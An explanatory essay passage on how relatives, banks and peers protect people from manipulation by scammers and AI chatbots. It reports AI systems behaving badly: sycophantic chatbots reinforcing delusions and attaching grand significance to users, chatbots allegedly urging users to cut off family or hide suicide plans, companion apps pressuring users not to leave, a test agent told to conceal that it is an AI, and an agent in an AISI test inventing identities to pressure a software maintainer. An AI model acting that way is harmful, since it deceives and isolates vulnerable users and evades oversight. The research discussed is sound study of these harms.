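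A short factual correction doesn't weaken an attachment once a relationship exists, and something similar happens with public figures. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) examined how a note affects the person who posted the claim. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, concludes that people whose posts receive notes don't lose a meaningful number of followers. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes mainly shortened long chains of reposts. This suggests that notes have less effect on people who get a post directly from its author, perhaps because they are loyal to the author or share their beliefs. Someone who has exchanged thousands of private messages with a fraudster is likely to be more loyal than an ordinary follower.

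The experiments also tested claims that most participants had no personal stake in. A woman has nothing to lose by accepting that hot baths don't prevent COVID-19, so that is easier than accepting that her fiancé is a fraud. Even for these easier claims, a single reply has only small effects.

Community Notes shows a note only when people who usually disagree both rate it helpful, and that rule might be more useful to families than the notes themselves. Avery's claim that Mandy's friends were jealous would have been less convincing if Mandy's best friend and an ex-husband who couldn't stand that friend had both read the messages and reached the same conclusion. Nobody appears to have tested this with fraud victims, and it would have worked only if Mandy had been willing to show both of them the messages.

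## What changes when people confide mainly in an AI companion?

A public correction works only if somebody else sees the false claim, and usually nobody else sees what a chatbot tells a person who confides in it. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not the company designed it for that. Gressel and colleagues have tested how well chatbots can play the scammer, but most AI companions have no criminal behind them, so a worried relative may find no stolen money. There may also be no false identity to expose, because the user usually knows he is talking to software.

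### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship or emotional support vary widely with the question asked. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites American surveys in which 4 per cent of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10 per cent for emotional support or advice. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites others in which 16 per cent of adults have used AI for companionship and 24 per cent for mental health. The higher figures may include people who tried it once. In Britain, an estimated 8 per cent of adults use AI for emotional purposes every week.

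The figures are higher for teenagers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once and 13 per cent used one daily. A third had at some point taken a serious matter to an AI companion instead of to a person. Doing this once doesn't mean that a teenager generally prefers chatbots, and none of these surveys shows how many people have a chatbot as their main confidant.

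*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members and found that relationships often grew out of practical use, without the user looking for a companion. A mother who sees her son using ChatGPT for his homework therefore can't tell from the app what else he discusses with it.

### Does the chatbot replace human company?

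*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of this question, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. About 12 months later, 439 of them responded again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

The researchers measured how large a part chatbots played in people's daily lives, whether people used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed. At the second survey, people who scored higher on any of these measures spent less time with others in person (standardized coefficients of −0.17, −0.14 and −0.15, respectively). The first coefficient means that someone one standard deviation above average on that measure spends 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, other things being equal. That would put an otherwise typical person at about the 43rd percentile for time spent with others,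 instead of the 50th.

People who spent more time with others also reported higher well-being, with coefficients of 0.14 to 0.15. Multiplying these by the coefficients linking chatbot use to time with others gives about −0.02 for the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through human contact, which is very small for an average user.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use, so although they adjusted for people's earlier well-being and chatbot use, they couldn't adjust for earlier contact with others. A man who started chatting every night after moving to a new city and losing touch with his friends would look the same in the data as a man who started chatting first.

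Dropout adds to the uncertainty. At the start, the people who returned had been less happy and had chatted less than the 743 who didn't, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for this. Measuring contact in both surveys would at least have shown whether it fell after people began chatting more.

Short experiments have had more favourable results. De Freitas, who ran some of them, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up. In a six-week study, students with a wellness chatbot became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. But in another experiment, texting a randomly chosen human peer each day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly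 in person first, which may have helped.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) tested how companion chatbots affect human relationships. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Some committed users spend hours with their companions, though, so the study is only weak evidence that their relationships are unharmed.

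Cathy Fang and colleagues ran a larger trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). For four weeks, participants used ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and the researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and socialised less by the end, whichever version they had. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used it, so this finding has the same weakness as Zhang's. The trial also can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone used one.

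Chatbots probably give many people brief relief from loneliness, but it is still unclear whether they reduce human contact over a year. Even if the average effect is small, a few people could withdraw almost completely, and their families are the most likely to step in.

### How flattery can produce certainty

Some of the most worrying cases involve a delusional spiral, in which a user grows increasingly confident in a false belief over a long exchange with a chatbot that keeps validating it. The usual suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy alone could mislead someone who reasons perfectly.

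Suppose a woman is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and that in fact they are. She starts at 50 per cent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states a view. The more she believes something, the more likely she is to say it.
2. The bot looks at two relevant facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot chooses what to tell her. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever will most strengthen the view she has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up.
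4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, treating the reply as an impartial one.

If a user happens to say that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic reply raises her belief in that claim from 50 to 60 per cent. This makes her more likely to repeat it, and the bot will then support it again. Each reply supporting the false claim multiplies the odds she gives it by 1.5, so once such replies outnumber those against it by 12, she is over 99 per cent sure it is true. An impartial bot would produce that imbalance by chance in fewer than one conversation in 100.

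Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more simulated users became 99 per cent sure of a false claim than with an impartial bot. The share rose with sycophancy, reaching half when every reply was sycophantic. The other half became certain of the truth, because the bot was designed only to agree with users. The researchers cite tests that measured sycophancy in leading real models at 50 to 70 per cent.

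In the model, preventing the bot from inventing things reduced the number of spirals but didn't end them, because the bot could still choose which true facts to mention.

| How the bot replies | Chance that it supports a false view she has just stated | Chance that it supports a true view she has just stated |
|---|---|---|
| Impartially | 40% | 60% |
| Sycophantically, with true facts only | 64% | 84% |
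| Sycophantically, with invented facts allowed | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, the bot tells her only accurate facts, but it still supports her false view unless both facts point towards the truth, which happens 36 per cent of the time.

Another remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues gave the woman full knowledge of how a sycophantic bot works, but she had to work out from its replies how sycophantic hers was. She was much less likely to spiral. If most replies were sycophantic, she soon noticed and discounted them. Moderate sycophancy was harder to detect, and she still spiralled more often than with an impartial bot. Combining a warning with a factual bot didn't eliminate the problem either. Selected truths misled a warned user more than inventions did, probably because they left fewer signs of flattery.

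The simulated woman hears only from the bot. Chandra and colleagues didn't add a friend, but the odds calculation applied earlier to Avery's warnings suggests that one would help most early, before she is nearly certain. If a friend's doubt cut the odds she gives the falsehood to a quarter, her belief in it would fall from 60 to 27 per cent, but from 99 only to 96. At 27 per cent she would also usually state the true view, and the bot would start to reinforce that instead.

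Real users may give a friend's doubt less weight than users in the model do, especially if the bot has helped them explain it away. The model also leaves out love, mental illness and lack of sleep. It shows that flattery can cause a spiral without them, but not how often this happens.

### What real conversations contained

Moore and colleagues examined the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers used an AI model to search for 28 kinds of content and checked a sample by hand. The model's labels matched those chosen by most human raters in about 78 per cent of the sample.

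Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. In 21.2 per cent of chatbot messages, the chatbot wrote as if it were sentient, and in 37.5 per cent it attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, one above 70 per cent and the other above 80 per cent.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average. Romantic messages may have kept people chatting, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next few messages. Romance scammers mirror their targets in a similar way, although the chatbot may only have been continuing in the same style.

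All 19 people had come to harm, so we can't tell from the logs how often the same features appear in harmless conversations. Most of the chats used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Raters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-4o claimed consciousness and reinforced delusions, while its successor, GPT-5, tended to calm the user. But one GPT-5 reply redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence, and Moore and colleagues found sycophancy with GPT-5 too.

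### Have chatbots turned users against their families?

Reports of chatbots encouraging users to distance themselves from family and other people who could help come from journalists, relatives and lawsuits. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues, citing The New York Times, write that he cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) collects similar press reports. In one, a chatbot encouraged a user with bipolar disorder to cut off people who were helping. In another, a mother said that a chatbot had portrayed her son's parents as dangerous and advised him to stop taking his medication.

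Futurism's *OpenAI Says It Will Let Users Add Trusted Contacts* counted at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over users' safety by March 2026. The best known was filed by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. Their complaint alleges that he told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family might find it and stop him, and that the chatbot urged him not to. If that is true, ChatGPT discouraged the step most likely to bring in a third party. OpenAI has denied causing his death and says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

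Megan Garcia alleges that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, withdrew from offline activities as he became attached to a Character.AI persona, before he died by suicide. The company agreed to settle her lawsuit in January 2026, so no trial tested her claim.

A transcript that proves what a chatbot wrote still doesn't show that its messages caused someone to withdraw. Torres might have cut off his family anyway once he believed that his world was false. A court would also need to see the rest of the conversation, including any advice from the chatbot to talk to relatives.

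The largest collection of reports has the same limitation. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Social isolation appeared in 56.8 per cent of them and relationship breakdown in 33 per cent. Nobody verified the accounts, and people who had enjoyed using a chatbot had little reason to send one.

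Judging from the published totals, isolation appeared in about 84 per cent of the 90 reports by relatives, partners and friends, but in only about 31 per cent of the 95 reports by users themselves. The form for relatives included a direct question about isolation, which probably raised their figure. People in a spiral may also fail to recognise that they have withdrawn. If so, someone who lives with a heavy user may be the first to notice.

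### What has ended a spiral

The best-documented recovery from a delusion reinforced by a chatbot involved a second chatbot. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, 2025) describes how Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him. He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

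Gemini may have done better because it hadn't seen the earlier conversation. When the two reporters had Gemini and another chatbot, Claude, continue the conversation from the middle, both responded much as ChatGPT had. So a relative who suggests a second opinion from a chatbot should ask the user to start a new conversation and describe the idea as somebody else's. This is only one case, and a second chatbot that also flatters its users could make the same mistake.

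Another man, whom CNN calls James, recognised his own delusion when he read an article about Brooks. The article came from a stranger, as Project Sunbird's letters did, and James could compare its details with his own experience without having to defend himself to anyone.

Clear published cases of a relative or friend ending a spiral are harder to find. Morrin and colleagues recorded recovery in only eight of the 185 reports and did not say what caused it. This low count doesn't show that relatives usually fail, because a sister who talks her brother out of an odd idea in the first week has little reason to contact a support group or a journalist.

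#### When concern sounds like contempt

Users of AI companions have reason to expect criticism. On the Reddit forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, members share pictures of themselves with their AI partners, report feeling less lonely, and support each other against stigma. Many say the relationship has improved their lives overall, although the researchers looked only at the most popular posts, and unhappy accounts may attract fewer votes. If a brother tells such a user "it's just a program," she already knows that, and she has probably heard it from people who were mocking her.

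The forum's members are real people, so they could act as third parties. They can discuss an AI relationship without ridicule, which makes it easier for someone to admit to a problem. But they may also be reluctant to call a relationship harmful when outsiders already call all of their relationships harmful. The forum bans discussion of whether AI is conscious. This prevents many arguments, but it also gives members less chance to question the belief that AI is conscious, which often appears in delusional spirals.

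Some users stay loyal to a chatbot even after they stop believing what it told them. One person in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected accepted that the chatbot might have lied, but wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight." Mr S similarly stayed in touch with the woman who had led him into a fake investment.

Companion apps can encourage this loyalty. De Freitas describes an audit of five major platforms, all of which responded to people trying to leave a conversation with emotional pressure, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" He argues that the user then feels responsible for the companion as well as comforted by it. If he is right, a parent who asks a lonely teenager to delete the app may seem to be asking her to abandon someone.

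Suddenly removing an AI companion can also cause distress. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when the companion app Soulmate shut down. A company made that decision, not a parent, but the reactions are a reason for families to agree on a gradual reduction where there is no immediate danger, and to plan what the person will do with the free time.

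### What outsiders can no longer see

A romance scammer eventually asks for money, which gives a bank clerk or cashier a chance to step in. An AI companion may be free or cost the same small amount every month. Even if it has persuaded someone to give up his job or his medication, bank staff will see no unusual payments.

Outsiders also have nobody to meet or investigate. Jackie Crenshaw's niece could speak to "Brandon", and a detective could in principle have discovered who he was. A chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far and on anything it has stored about the user, so a father who opens the same app on his own phone will probably get polite, sensible answers and may conclude that his son is exaggerating.

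Conversations with an AI companion are usually private. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but her job search seemed to explain it. She later died by suicide.

However, a chatbot conversation leaves a complete written record, unlike a year of phone calls. If the user agrees to show it to someone he trusts, that person can see when an idea first appeared and how the chatbot responded to doubts. Reading it secretly might reveal as much, but would give the user a good reason to hide more.

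The record may also alarm a relative unnecessarily. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, meaning dependence that becomes compulsive, crowds out other relationships or weakens a person's own judgement. At least one sign appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, but they found evidence of harm in only 10.5 per cent. A single message such as "you're the only one who understands me" is therefore weak evidence of danger. Several signs that keep recurring are more worrying, especially if the person has also stopped seeing friends.

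### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

One company now offers to alert someone outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature in May. It works like this:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature does nothing until they do.
3. If OpenAI's automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
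4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI says it aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to talk about it.

The contact doesn't see the conversation. Users can change or remove their contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw.

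Step 3 lets the user speak for herself before anyone else does, and the human review should prevent some false alarms. The feature could help many people if they turned it on. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, but also reports that someone in crisis may find the feature difficult to set up. Choosing a contact before a crisis would be better, as brokerage customers do when they name a trusted contact.

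The people who most need the feature may be the least likely to use it. Futurism points out that some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want anyone they know to find out. Rottenberg had chosen not to tell the people closest to her, so she might not have named any of them as a contact.

Trusted Contact also doesn't address manipulation. Its published trigger is self-harm, so it wouldn't alert anyone if a user stopped speaking to his family or came to believe that ChatGPT was conscious. If such a user did mention self-harm, his contact would learn that he was at risk but not that the chatbot had been encouraging his delusion. A user who had come to distrust his sister could also remove her as his contact.

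OpenAI could extend the alerts to delusional conversations, but mistakes would be more common because such conversations are harder to recognise. Even Morrin's clinically experienced raters agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions. ChatGPT has about 900 million users a week, so if a monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them, reviewers would have 90,000 mistaken cases to examine every week, including some people who were writing novels or discussing their religion.

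Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could instead join a flagged conversation directly. That would reach people who have nobody to name as a contact, and the responder could read what the chatbot had written. The company would then have a role like a bank's, since it can see suspicious activity and interrupt it. But a bank that questions a payment is usually investigating someone else's deception, whereas an AI company would be judging its own product, sometimes with a financial interest in keeping the user. Outside researchers could check the company's decisions if they had anonymised records, including those of conversations it examined and decided not to interrupt.

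## Do these defences survive when many people are manipulated at once?

A bank hold, a warning letter or a sister's phone call works only if the person responsible for it hasn't been manipulated too and has time to act. Either condition can fail even with one target. The first fails, for example, when a scammer also wins over the target's parents. If manipulators could reach many more people at once, the target's friends might also be targets, and the staff who normally step in might have a long queue of cases.

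### How much of the work can AI take over?

Someone has to write the thousands of messages that a long manipulation requires, which has limited how many people a gang can cultivate. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

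In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent found targets and built trust with them in scripted text conversations. The other 13 per cent took the money, laundered it and ran the business. The split may differ elsewhere, but it suggests that a chatbot could attempt most of the work.

All 34 scam insiders interviewed about AI since late 2024 said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None reported an AI system building a whole relationship by itself; trafficked workers were still cheaper. Insiders also said that gangs trusted only senior staff to extract the money at the end. If an AI system brought the same few senior staff ten times as many trusting targets, they couldn't deal with them all, so losses would probably rise less than tenfold.

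Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the trust-building. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each volunteer would text two people for a week. One of the two was an AI agent. It sent short messages with small typing errors and realistic delays, restarted the conversation after long silences, and had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

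Of the 22 volunteers who finished, ten (46 per cent) installed the app at the AI's request and four (18 per cent) at the human's. Because everyone dealt with both partners, this gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The result for trust is firmer, since volunteers gave the AI higher trust scores and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

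The two requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. The university staff had less practice than real scammers and less to fear from failing. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over a pension. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI would do the work of a compound's low-level staff two and a half times as well. It is still good evidence that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week without the other person realising, which is much of what that work requires.

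*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four larger experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI with expert persuaders. In three of them, people gave their opinion on a British policy question before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. In the fourth, professional fundraisers persuaded people to give charity about 7p more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave, while AI persuaded them to give about 21p more.

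AI's persuasive advantage over debaters seems to come from writing more, faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI posing as a fiancé would lose much of its advantage because it would have to text like a person. But the coached debaters were about twice as persuasive as members of the public, so a scam compound would still want thousands of AI workers at that level.

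AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. This is less reassuring if a manipulator writes every day, which the experiments didn't test. The persuaders were also all strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. A sister may therefore still have an advantage.

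### Five friends or one source

Suppose a woman has five people she might confide in, and each has a 50 per cent chance of believing the manipulator's story and being no help. If those risks are independent, all five fail her only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If all five instead rely on one source of information that has a 50 per cent chance of being compromised, they all fail her 50 per cent of the time, even though each person is no more likely to fail than before.

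Real friendships probably lie between these extremes. The middle row below assumes a 10 per cent chance that something misleads everyone at once. The rest of the time, each person independently has a one in two chance of being misled. All the numbers are invented.

| How confidants come to be misled | Chance of losing all five | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3.1% | 0.1% |
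| 10% chance of a shared failure, otherwise independently | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| All through one source | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, doubling the number of friends barely helps, because the risk cannot fall below 10 per cent however many friends she has. She would gain more from one friend who gets information from a different source. This is why Madoff's investors could consult several friends in the same social circle and still learn nothing useful.

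A chatbot could become this kind of shared source. If a woman and her sister ask the same model whether an investment is genuine, any mistake it makes consistently will reach both of them. Asking in separate conversations may still help, since a delusional spiral in one doesn't carry over to a new one. Asking an accountant helps more, provided the accountant doesn't ask the same chatbot.

### What is one dissenter worth?

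One honest friend may not be enough if everyone else the target hears from supports the manipulator. In the classic experiments on this, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), Solomon Asch had groups of male students say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were working for him, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. People doing the task alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, while the 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave its wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time.

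Students made a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answer as when the group was unanimous. In another version, the dissenter's answers were further from the truth than the group's, and the students' errors still fell to 9 per cent. So a brother who wrongly suspects that his sister's fiancé is married may still help her act on her own doubts.

When Asch varied the size of the group, participants gave wrong answers 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Larger groups added little. If this holds elsewhere, a manipulator needs about three fake friends to put pressure on somebody, which a human team could manage without AI. AI would mainly let manipulators do this to many more people.

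Losing an ally can undo the benefit of having had one. When the truthful partner joined the majority after six rounds, students went on to make about as many errors as those who had never had a partner. When he left the room instead, some of his effect remained. A manipulator may therefore do more damage by winning over a target's friend than by driving the friend away.

Asch's basic finding replicates well. Franzen and Mader (*The power of social influence*, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when they paid people for correct answers. They cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 per cent. Their experiment used unanimous groups, so it didn't retest the value of an ally.

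Critics think textbooks draw too gloomy a lesson from Asch's conformity experiments. *Manufacturing Pessimism* notes that about 68 per cent of answers under group pressure were independent. According to *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, when the majority made up more than 80 per cent of the group but was not unanimous, participants disagreed with it 95 per cent of the time.

Still, a woman can't check whether her fiancé exists as easily as Asch's students could check the lines in front of them. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment with 90 people in which a cash reward for accuracy halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. Judging an investment is hard and the stakes are high, so people may rely on others even more than Asch's students did. That would increase a real friend's influence, but also that of the fake friends.

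### Manufactured peers

The best-documented slow manipulation with fake peers targeted Lasse Collin, a programmer who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby. Many versions of the Linux operating system use xz, a free program for compressing files. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful contributions. From April 2022 two other apparent users, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained about slow progress and pressed him to hand over control. Collin told them that he had long-term mental health problems. Ens said he was sorry, but that "the community desires more".

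Collin gave Tan more responsibility, and by the end of 2022 Tan could change the program directly. In February 2024 Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) concludes that the complainers were probably fakes, partly because many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* says this view is widespread, but adds that volunteers often face such criticism. Collin therefore had little reason to find the complaints suspicious.

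Andres Freund, a software engineer who had no part in running xz, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine had become slow. Within two days of his private warning, Linux distributors had begun to remove the affected versions. Freund had never come to trust Tan, and his evidence didn't depend on what anybody told him. He found the backdoor by luck, more than two years after the manipulation began.

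Nothing in the xz case required AI, but software can now imitate people the target already knows. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, received a message that made him suspicious, then joined a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, but the familiar faces reassured him, and he sent about $25 million to fraudsters. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

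Fraudsters can do something similar to families with cloned voices. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call and heard crying that she was sure was her daughter's. A man then demanded a ransom. While he kept her on the line, other parents who were with her called for help and established within minutes that her daughter was safe. This separate check saved DeStefano's money. Nobody appears to have proved that software produced the voice.

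Both were quick frauds, but the technique also suits slow ones. Lyla's scammer sent investment tips from her sister's hacked number, and a cloned voice could have made them more convincing. According to Gressel and colleagues, scam workers routinely use face-swapping software for short "verification" video calls, so a relative can no longer treat a video call as proof that the fiancé is real. Calling a relative back on a number the family already uses is still a good check, unless a scammer has taken over that number.

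Researchers also worry about fake peers on a much larger scale. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and coordinate towards a goal while varying what they say. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could look like many unconnected people who had each reached the same conclusion.

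Software running fake accounts could imitate agreement between political opponents. This would be a problem for Community Notes, which treats such agreement as a sign that a note is helpful. The software would have to build up a convincing rating history for each account, but AI agents are well suited to slow, repetitive work.

Most of this is projection, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components of swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Both papers are about public opinion, and neither provides evidence that a swarm has posed as one person's circle of friends for months.

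### Could staff cope with ten times as many cases?

UK Finance (2026) says that criminals are using AI to "industrialise operations", but it doesn't estimate how many more cases this will cause. The Banking Protocol produced 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, or about 33 a day. If that rose tenfold to 330 a day, and each call took two officers two hours, police would need about 165 eight-hour shifts a day, or fewer than four for each of Britain's 45 forces. That isn't impossible, though police would have to take those officers from other work.

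The effect on bank staff depends on how many honest customers they already question. The first column below comes from the earlier example, in which 200 of 100,000 customers asking to make large payments were fraud victims. The second raises the number of victims to 2,000 and is based on three assumptions: staff remain equally good at spotting victims, a conversation clears 95 per cent of honest customers, and no victim persuades staff to let the payment through.

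| | 200 victims | 2,000 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whom staff question | 2,156 | 3,560 |
| Share of those customers who are victims | 7% | 45% |
| Customers who go on to meet the police | 260 | 1,698 |

If there were ten times as many victims, staff would have only 65 per cent more conversations with customers, because most of the customers they question now aren't being defrauded. Their suspicions would also be right much more often, which might make customers take their questions more seriously. Calls to the police would rise about six and a half times.

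The hardest cases would strain banks the most because they take so much staff time. Santander's 23-person Break the Spell team needed six weeks to persuade Derek. With ten times as many customers like him, the bank would need about 230 staff or have to give each customer a tenth of the time. A bank's software can hold ten times as many payments without much difficulty, but a hold achieves little if nobody has time to talk to the customer before it ends.

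Automated checks can't yet replace family and bank staff. Gressel and colleagues ran three content filters on 250 invented week-long conversations from the early, friendly stages of romance scams. One filter flagged 18.8 per cent of them and the other two flagged 2 per cent or less, but every flag was for an innocent message. One of the two filters with the lower rates had caught 97.6 per cent of invented tax scams, which contain obvious threats. Asking the chatbot whether it was an AI didn't work either. The researchers gave three leading models the agent's instructions and asked each of them this repeatedly, and none answered that it was.

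AI could also help the defenders. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A bank might offer customers a similar conversation during a hold, when no staff are free. But a customer who trusts her fiancé hasn't agreed to talk, as volunteers in an experiment have, and can close the chat window.

### Do personal ties hold up?

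Relatives have one advantage over banks and police because almost every new victim has relatives of their own. Ten times as many cases would overwhelm a team of 23, but a family with one victim would still have only one person to help, unless the manipulators had also reached other members.

Meeting in person is also hard to fake. A gang can copy the voices of a thousand victims' relatives, but it can't convincingly replace those relatives face to face. The scam against Lyla, for example, came to light when she met her real sister. Groups that surround people with real company, as the Unification Church did at its weekends, need many committed members, and AI does little to reduce that need. Together with Asch's results, this supports the hopeful view that a person who regularly sees one unaffected friend has a good chance of keeping some independent judgement.

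One reason for pessimism is that honest friends already often fail to stop manipulation, as Mandy's did. Many people also have no one to see in person, because they have moved abroad or outlived their friends. And people who meet every week can still mislead each other without meaning to, as Madoff's investors did.

Widespread fakery would also give manipulators a new way to discredit relatives. A scammer could tell a woman that her sister's worried voice on the phone was a clone, and she would have read enough news stories to find this plausible. Her sister could prove otherwise by visiting, if she lives near enough. Schroeder and colleagues foresee a similar problem online, in which people dismiss real users as bots.

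Social ties probably protect a person best when they see someone sceptical face to face and are willing to talk about the new relationship. Ties probably protect least when all of the person's friendships are online. Researchers could test part of this safely by asking people to make a harmless judgement in a group chat full of AI participants. They would randomly give some people a real friend who disagrees with the group, either in the chat or in the room.

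### Which scenarios are still hypothetical?

In the cases described so far, either a person directs the manipulation or, as with AI companions, a chatbot flatters its user without any apparent plan. Some researchers also worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that such a system could use persuasion to influence its auditors.

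No published case shows an AI system deciding for itself to cultivate someone for months and cut them off from their friends. A widely used model deliberately turning millions of users against their relatives at the same time is also hypothetical, as is a swarm winning over a target's family as well as the target. The closest observed event is described in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026). During a cyber test with open internet access and some safety filters off, an agent invented identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

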